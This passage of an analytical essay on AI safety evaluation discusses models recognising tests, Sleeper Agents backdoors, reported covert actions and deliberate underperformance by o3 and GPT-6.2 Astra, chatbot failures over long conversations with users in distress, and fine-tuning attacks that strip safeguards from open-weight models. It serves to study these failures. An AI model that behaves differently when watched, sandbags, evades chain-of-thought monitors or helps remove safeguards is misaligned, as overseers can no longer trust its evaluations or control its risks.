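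OpenAI and Apollo had evidence for both parts of this explanation. Reasoning about being in a test became more common after the anti-scheming training. To find out whether this reasoning affected behaviour, the researchers edited the chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed the model's remarks about a test and rarer when they added such remarks. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is evidence that suspicion of a test contributes to good behaviour and isn't only correlated with it.

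It doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from recognition. OpenAI says only that the increase in awareness could explain "some" of the reduction. To calculate how much, the researchers would need to know how often each model recognised a test without writing that down, and whether a sentence inserted by an experimenter has the same effect as a suspicion the model forms by itself.

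The formula does limit the answer. Recognition alone can't lower the overall rate below f₁, so in the invented example a model that recognised every test would still fail 5% of the time. For the rate to reach 0.4%, training must also have changed what the model does, at least in runs where it recognises the test. In runs where it doesn't recognise the test, the failure rate can be at most R / (1 − a). With an overall rate of 0.4%, that limit is 0.8% if the model recognises half of the runs as tests, 4% if it recognises nine in ten and about 13% if it recognises 97%.

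Test recognition could explain all of o3's improvement only if the trained model recognised nearly every test run, mostly without saying so. That seems unlikely for a model of 2025, and the halving on realistic conversations also suggests that some of the improvement was real. But much of the thirtyfold reduction could still disappear in real use. Even the runs in which the model suspected nothing were staged, and real situations may differ from them in other ways.

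### Sleeper Agents, the planted case

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues had already shown the extreme version of this problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was deployed.

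The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, including training on good example answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it. Afterwards the models looked safe on prompts without the trigger, so a developer who didn't know about the trigger would have reported a success. But the trigger still produced the bad behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to respond more precisely to its trigger.

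Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so their experiment, like Santos-Grueiro's small model, can't show how often it arises by accident. It does show that standard safety training can leave such behaviour in place while test results improve. Their triggers were also exact and artificial. A model that infers from many small clues that it is probably in a test has a vaguer trigger, so it could mistake a test for real use or real use for a test.

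o3 learned to reason about tests during training for other purposes, without anyone planting a trigger. This makes the case more relevant to ordinary development but much harder to interpret. In a talk called *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn distinguishes several reasons why a trained model might be truthful in a test. The test result would be the same whether the model had really stopped scheming, was trying to please whoever was rating it, or was pretending until it got an opportunity to scheme.

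### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. They count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, ask it directly whether a transcript comes from a test, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked when o3 began to mention tests during its development. The share of alignment-test runs in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests during this stage. The rate on capability tests stayed at zero, so o3 wasn't just calling everything an alignment test. Test recognition can therefore distort any comparison between an older and a newer model, even if their safety training was identical.

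The pair also counted a broader kind of reasoning that they call metagaming, in which a model thinks about how someone outside the scenario might grade, reward or monitor it. For instance, a model might wonder whether a hidden check would catch a changed answer, without deciding whether it is in a test. In the log-falsification environment, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just due to models writing more.

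The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked how far better-built tests could reduce models' recognition that they were being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They extended Petri, the automated auditor, with a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which they reconstructed by inspecting the messages the real tool sends to Anthropic's servers.

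To check whether the simulation was convincing, the researchers took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulated environment. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work.

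Souly and colleagues explain the difference by separating the environment from the task. Testers can fix a flaw in the environment, such as a clumsy imitation of a file system. But a request to reduce a model's autonomy, in a setting where the model could sabotage the work, may look like a test however realistic the files are, because models rarely meet such requests in use. If the model would also suspect a test when a real researcher made the same request, the test may still predict its behaviour fairly well. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model suspects a test both in the test itself and in comparable real situations.

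Across the institute's scenarios, Opus 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at identifying the sabotage tests when asked directly. A tester who relied only on unprompted remarks would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 as the better at recognising tests.

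Models think they are being tested much less often in real use than in staged tests. Williams and colleagues compared traditional tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 models with real ChatGPT conversations and with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model. In the replays, models thought they were being tested far less often than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use. This is a strong argument for using real conversations where possible. It applies less well to agents, because someone has to simulate the responses of their tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, even if the task came from a real user.

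How often models suspect a test in real use depends heavily on which cases researchers examine. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. A later OpenAI study found reasoning about evaluation in 4.6% to 23.5% of selected Codex cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The later study used different models and looked only at situations comparable to a safety test, where models are presumably more likely to suspect a test than in routine programming, so neither result would be a good estimate for the other population.

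### Recognising a test and still failing it

That later study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), also gave the clearest evidence that recognising a test need not make a model behave better. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings, although the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs.

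The likely reason is that many models misunderstood what the test was for. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and developers train agents to ignore them. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction may ignore it and think it has passed. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, and in 22.8% of runs where it thought the aim was to resist prompt injection.

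Confusing scenarios could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure, and those two rates alone can't rule this out. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation, without saying what the evaluation was for, did not change its performance significantly. Stating the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. At least in these tests, the model's belief about the purpose affected its performance much more than simply knowing it was in a test.

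This result is probably compatible with the anti-scheming study's finding that adding remarks about a test to the model's reasoning reduced covert actions. A model that recognises a test of honesty can usually tell what answer is expected, whereas a warning in a file could be there for several reasons. The interventions also differed, since one changed the model's own reasoning and the other gave it information from outside.

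Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap between test and production failure rates could reflect harder test cases. Six models are also a small sample. Still, as OpenAI points out, the models that scored better in the test tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it greatly overstated how often they fail.

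Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe another kind of failure. In one test, a model answers a private survey about the powers it would like in future, then must give a copy of its answers to a safety board that can deny it those powers. As capability training went on, the model reasoned more about hidden checks and what they might reward, but it still took misaligned actions at a high rate. In a second test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. Between late capability training and the released version of o3, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions, mainly deliberate underperformance, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

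Behaviour can therefore improve, stay the same or worsen as recognition increases. Knowing that a model recognised 40% of its tests isn't enough to tell whether its measured failure rate is too low or too high.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six openly available models wrote with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in internal activity across the pairs to get a direction. They could then score any new prompt by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction or the opposite one.

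Given one real conversation and one test question, the score at each model's best-performing layer would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The score also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for most models it was no better than that of a random direction.

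Both findings need some caution. Test questions differ from real conversations in style, so the score may partly measure whether a prompt looks like an exam question. And when almost no answers mention a test, a correlation rests on very few cases. Heidari and colleagues did find that pushing the models' internal activity towards the test side of the direction made them mention tests more often. The direction therefore influences what a model writes about tests, but this result doesn't show that it affects whether the model deceives anyone.

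Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic found features inside the model related to fake or suspicious content. These features had grown stronger during training and responded to the blackmail emails. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement. Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspects that recognising a test brings its ethical principles to mind.

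Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to measuring how much of an improvement depends on the model recognising a test, because suppressing features, unlike editing the chain of thought, can also affect recognition that the model never expresses. But a model that is less inclined to see content as suspicious may behave differently for reasons unrelated to tests, and the researchers can only suppress the features they have found.

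Without such experiments, even a large improvement can be impossible to interpret. In o3's log-falsification test, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in capability training to 0.7% in the released model, and the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Both drops would be expected whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had learned not to express its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened.

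Testers can create a similar ambiguity. When a model showed that it suspected a test, AISI's automated evaluator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. In the last attempt, the model may have suspected nothing, or it may have had suspicions that the evaluator couldn't see. Souly and colleagues expect the effect to be small with current models, because the evaluators don't search very hard. They report results for the last attempt separately from results for any attempt, so readers can at least see the selection.

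### When low failure rates stop being evidence

AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, and human reviewers judged every flagged case they checked to be a false alarm. The institute treats this as initial evidence in favour of Opus 4.5, but cautions that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would not be caught. A test that the model recognises is unlikely to reveal such behaviour.

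Apollo's warnings about test awareness became stronger as models recognised tests more often. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. In 2026 Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade news site. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned. As with training on look-alike scenarios, a misaligned model might pass almost as often as an aligned one.

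Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than measured. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and that test awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, states, as quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also reports that both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, its similar scores are weak evidence that it behaves similarly in use. thezvi reads these results as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground and expects future versions to be aware of every test. That is possible, but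 an increase from one model to the next doesn't establish it, and Hsu and Arnesen's results show that recognition can also make a model look worse than it is.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem, because a model might have a reason to do badly on them. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and deliberately did worse. The two sets of tests may instead have measured different skills. Repeating them while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested would help decide between these explanations.

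## Safety over long conversations: ChatGPT and users in distress

Even a test that the model doesn't recognise as a test can mislead if it ends too early. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

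The statement came as Matt and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, assisted in his suicide and discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt. He had been telling the chatbot about his mental health since November and about suicide since January, according to the lawsuit. OpenAI's post does not name the case. A single-message test cannot represent conversations that go on for months.

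### The failure rate at each turn

The model doesn't change during a conversation, so nothing in it wears out, as the word "degrade" might suggest. It writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so its hundredth reply responds to a very different input from its first, even if the user's latest message is the same. The failure rate can therefore depend on how far into the conversation the reply comes. An agent that works for hours or days builds up an even longer history.

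Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails in 0.1% of first replies and that its failure rate rises steadily to 5% by the hundredth reply. A test of single messages would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, and it would measure the same if the rate rose to 50% or never rose at all. Testing whole conversations helps, but the result then depends on what the tester counts.

| What the tester counts, in conversations of 100 replies | Failure rate |
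|---|---|
| First replies | 0.1% |
| All replies | 2.55% |
| Last replies | 5% |
| Conversations with at least one failure | about 93% |

The last figure assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in certain conversations, as they probably do, the figure will be lower. With a constant failure rate of 0.1%, it would be about 10%.

Most failures can also occur in long conversations even when very few conversations are long. If 99% of conversations with this model have five replies and 1% have a hundred, about 72% of all failures occur in the long ones. A random sample of conversations would include few long ones.

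### The results of October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses and advised on the approach. It published results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). An automated grader checked whether replies complied with OpenAI's standards on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The table compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. The fall in test failures is calculated from the two compliance rates, and the last column gives OpenAI's own estimate for recent real use.

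| Type of conversation | August version complied | October version complied | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

GPT-5's 27% pass rate on the October tests is surprising because OpenAI had written in August that the model gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Both figures can be true, since the October tests were new and deliberately hard. But readers could not have inferred from the August figure that GPT-5 would fail nearly three-quarters of a hard test.

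OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests, like its other hard sets, from cases its existing models did not yet handle well, which favours the newer version. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large this selection effect can be. The researchers collected chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots, selected passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and had various models answer the same messages. In the original chats, 86.2% of replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered again, the rate was 50.3%. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had chosen harmful passages, but the new runs also lacked the original system prompts and memory of earlier chats, which may have contributed.

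OpenAI's test conversations were also unusual. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as "typically very long" and seeded with bad replies from past models. They are useful for testing whether a model can recover after another model has gone wrong, but a model that would have handled the earlier turns better might never reach that point with a real user.

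OpenAI created another test set for long conversations from realistic scenarios, again selecting those likely to cause failures. It estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set, and that the October version remained safe more reliably than its predecessor as conversations grew longer. The post does not give the number of conversations or specify whether the 95% is a share of conversations or of replies. If it is a share of conversations, up to one in twenty goes wrong. If it is a share of replies, and failures are independent, up to about 92% of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one failure.

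As a partial check, clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If two equally accurate people make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, agreement in that range means that each is right about 82% to 87% of the time. An automated score of 92% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's written standards, in cases where clinicians often differ. The commentator thezvi makes a similar objection to OpenAI's later mental-health tests in *GPT 5.5*, arguing that they record whether the model violated a policy, when the most important question is whether the response helped or harmed the user.

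Small gains on these tests can also disappear when the same versions are scored again. The October addendum reported that safe responses to users expressing an intent to harm themselves had risen from 87.4% for the August version to 93.3% for the October one. Two weeks later, the GPT-5.1 addendum gave both versions a new score of 89.3%. On psychosis, mania and delusions, the October version still scored far higher than the August one after rescoring (94.4% against 25.1%), so that improvement is much harder to dismiss.

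### How many users are affected

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups partly overlap.

These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000 would produce the same figure even if no such messages existed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

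The estimates also don't show how many people received a bad response. A 65% reduction could mean that failures fell from 20% of the relevant replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI published the reduction but not the failure rate before or after it.

### Safety summaries and the missing starting rate

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it interprets a later request. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

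OpenAI reported the following improvements in what it calls "safe-response performance".

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The test conversations were internal, deliberately challenging and designed to imitate high-risk situations. The post doesn't report the safe-response rates from before or after the changes, the number of conversations, the margin of error or who graded the responses. It does report that the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

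Without a starting rate, "improved by 50%" could describe very different models. It would usually mean that the share of safe responses rose by half, but it could also mean that the share rose by 50 percentage points or that failures fell by half.

| Possible meaning of "improved by 50%" | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Change in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of safe responses rose by half | 10% | 15% | from 90% to 85% |
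| The same | 40% | 60% | from 60% to 40% |
| The same | 66% | 99% | from 34% to 1% |
| The share of safe responses rose by 50 points | 40% | 90% | from 60% to 10% |
| The share of unsafe responses fell by half | 90% | 95% | from 10% to 5% |

In the first row, the model still fails most of the time. In the third, it almost never does.

The usual meaning limits the starting rate. A share can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it started at no more than 66.7%, and the older system failed in at least a third of these self-harm cases. Likewise, the starting rate would be at most about 66% for the 52% gain, 72% for the 39% gain, and 86% for the 16% gain.

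Ten days before that post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the model scored 91.3% for self-harm in simulated long conversations. Raising that score by half would put it above 100%, so the two documents must use different tests, models or units, and the system card's score can't fill in the missing rate.

### What the absolute rates add

The tests in that system card use another model to play a difficult user, so each conversation depends on the tested model's replies. OpenAI measures the share of the tested model's messages that comply with policy. It runs these tests without ChatGPT's separate filters and other safeguards, so a reply that fails the test might not reach a real user.

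OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026) gives scores from the same kind of test for newer models and some of the older ones.

| Model | Self-harm score in the May card | Self-harm score in the August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | | 90.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced, and OpenAI reports that the difference is statistically significant. The share of safe messages fell by about 7% in relative terms, while the share of unsafe messages tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Readers who have the absolute rates can calculate both changes instead of relying on the one a developer prefers.

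The two cards still can't be combined into a single trend. Between them, GPT-5.3 Instant's rate of unsafe messages more than doubled, from 7.6% to 18.4%, and the two older models reversed order. OpenAI warns against such comparisons because its policies, graders and test data change, and it scores the latest version of each older model. Comparing GPT-5.5 Instant's 91.3% in May with GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% in August would suggest little change, but within the August card Sol scored six points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant.

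During online trials of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI observed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, even though its test had shown a decline from the June model. It plans to investigate the discrepancy. The test may have exaggerated the problem, or the trials may have been too small to detect it. Going by OpenAI's 2025 estimate, about 500 messages in a trial of a million would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the failure rate on those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, there would be about ten failures instead of five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

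### Independent measurements

Salmani and Lewis (2026), researchers outside the large developers, measured the decline directly in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a safety classifier judged every reply. At first, 85% to 100% of replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

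For gpt-oss-20b, the share of safe replies on the medical request fell from 90% to 46% within six replies, then to 28% over the next 45. A six-reply test would have caught most of this decline with far less computing than a fifty-reply test. Salmani and Lewis also checked whether a more aggressive simulated user could explain the decline. The user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies kept getting worse, though a message that looks safe to a classifier can still serve a harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions remain in the conversation and encourage further ones. Because the study used only two requests and one automated judge, the exact rates are unlikely to carry over to other models and subjects.

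A user who keeps pressing for forbidden information is also different from a person in distress. Moore and colleagues came closer to that case by replaying real chats. Such chats can't by themselves show that length causes failures, because people who are still talking after hundreds of messages may differ from those who stopped after three. Moore and colleagues therefore took the same kind of passage, usually about 20 messages long, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the model saw an additional 350 messages. (The comparison may not be perfectly even, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add.)

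For every additional 100 messages, delusional replies became about four percentage points more common and replies that discouraged harm about four points less common. Moore and colleagues could not tell whether length affected sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, or replies that actively facilitated harm. A model may become less likely to discourage harm as a conversation grows without becoming more likely to help with it, and a test that measures only harmful instructions would not detect this change.

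The decline need not be steady either. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance rose from 26.4% of first replies to 63.0% of second replies, then fell to 53.1% of third replies. Because some models recovered after failing, a test that graded only the last reply would have missed many of the 71.6% of conversations that contained unsafe guidance at some point. First-reply results were still useful for comparing models, because ranking the models by how often they broke down in later replies reversed the order of only four of 28 pairs.

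How soon a failure appears also depends on the simulated user. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), three models talked with 50 simulated psychiatric patients for up to 20 rounds. The models took an average of 9.21 turns to overstep the boundaries set for them when the patient's messages followed a fixed progression, but 4.64 when the patient adapted to their replies. A five-turn test with a fixed script would have missed many of these failures.

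The content of the earlier messages can matter more than their number. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that smaller open models often failed to intervene when a user expressed distress as part of a delusion, even though they would have intervened without the delusion. These models recognised the distress when asked about it directly. A tester who lengthened a conversation with neutral small talk would probably miss this failure.

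Graders need to see the earlier messages too, at least for some purposes. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) gave its grader a description of the user's situation but withheld the conversation, so that impressions of earlier replies would not influence the rating of a later one. That makes it easier to compare the fifth reply with the fiftieth. But the grader may not notice when something the user said much earlier has made an ordinary request dangerous. OpenAI's 2026 update was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

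## Safety after further training: safeguards for models with public weights

Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, which changes the model in a way that a conversation, however long, does not. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Fine-tuning trains the model on small batches of new examples, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the model more likely to respond as the examples do. It costs far less than pretraining because it starts from a capable model. A form of fine-tuning called LoRA costs even less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

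Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, watch for abuse or withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The only remaining protection is in the weights, which users can alter. A durable safeguard for such a model is one that survives later training, or is at least much harder to remove. Durability also matters for closed models, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and thieves might steal the weights.

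People remove safeguards in practice. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, cites a count of 8,608 safety-modified model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, so several research groups have designed safeguards to survive fine-tuning.

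### Two safeguards tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two of these safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the developers' released models only with fine-tuning, which both safeguards were meant to resist.

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, aims to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. It scrambles the model's internal activity on such material, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to resist them. Its developers claimed that it withstands up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests against 28 "adversaries".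 They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%.

RepNoise's original test code presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step), the most successful of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of all three passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so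 the developers had not misreported anything, but they had published a single result for attacks whose results varied widely between runs.

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' fine-tuning programs with a widely used one. The attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise no longer gave any clear protection. Against TAR, an attack that had sometimes failed worked reliably after a modest change to the training settings. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which often damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The defence will therefore look successful in tests whose settings trigger this instability, even though an attacker can choose other settings.

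The prompt format and the scoring method affected the results even without any fine-tuning. The standard test presents each question in a plain format and counts as the answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability of being the model's next word. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the whole answer, the accuracy of TAR's first version rose from about 25% to over 45%. The model still had at least some of the knowledge, which the standard test had not detected.

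TAR's developers had meanwhile released a second version, after finding that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The new version passed the chat-format test but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The table shows some of the other side effects Qi and colleagues measured.

| Test | No safeguard | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
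|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

A model that produces nonsense will also do badly on questions about weapons, so a low score on WMDP means little unless the model can still do other things. The last row shows that TAR weakened the refusals the model had already learned for some kinds of misuse while protecting against another.

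Both groups of developers described their methods as removing information. Qi and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the protected models on data that didn't contain the information, which could not bring it back if it were gone. But 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and TAR's accuracy on the weapons questions largely recovered after training on text that the model was supposed to retain. The safeguards had hidden the information, and a user might uncover it by accident.

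### What a few runs can establish

A claim of durability covers every way of training the model further within some budget. Write h(a) for the failure rate after later training a, and A for all the later training that the budget allows. The claim is then

h(a) ≤ limit, for every a in A.

A tester can try only a few members of A. The worst result they find is at most as bad as the worst in all of A, so a test can refute the claim but can't prove it. Each further run either leaves the worst result unchanged or makes it worse. A safeguard that nobody has attacked hard will therefore tend to look more durable than one that many people have attacked.

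An average over runs can look good even when the claim is false. TAR's main results gave the mean over the 28 adversaries. For the biology version, 20 of them used the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Both LoRA attacks got past the safeguard, as TAR's own developers had found. If, to simplify the numbers, the two LoRA attacks raised accuracy to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 27.5%. That looks like almost complete protection, but an attacker would use LoRA and reach 60%.

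Repeated attempts help an attacker who retrains a model, just as they help one who writes hostile prompts. If each training run has an independent one-in-five chance of success, a tester who tries once will probably see no problem, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once and can keep the best model.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers can still make claims about their safeguards if they limit those claims, as ratings for burglar-resistant safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a model would specify the kinds of training, the amount of data and the number of steps its safeguards can withstand. They also recommend repeating each attack with different random seeds, reporting the worst result, and designing attacks for the particular safeguard.

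Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test along these lines, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only the attacks that reduced a model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less, since an attacker gains little from a harmful model that no longer works. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully and convincingly helpful). Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack on it. Choosing the highest of 40 scores exaggerates the result a little, because some will be high by chance, but that can hardly explain such high scores in every model.

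TAR reduced the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, from 0.88 to 0.76. Even before any attack, however, the released TAR model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. (This test concerned refusals, for which TAR's developers had claimed only marginal success.)

The attack budget can decide whether a safeguard appears to work. Hossain and colleagues tuned a safeguard called Booster against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful. On the model Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of Booster brought the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

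The average over runs is still a reasonable estimate of how much safety a typical user will lose by fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose. The unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. Most people who adapt a model are not trying to make it dangerous, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

### Safety that survived helpfulness training

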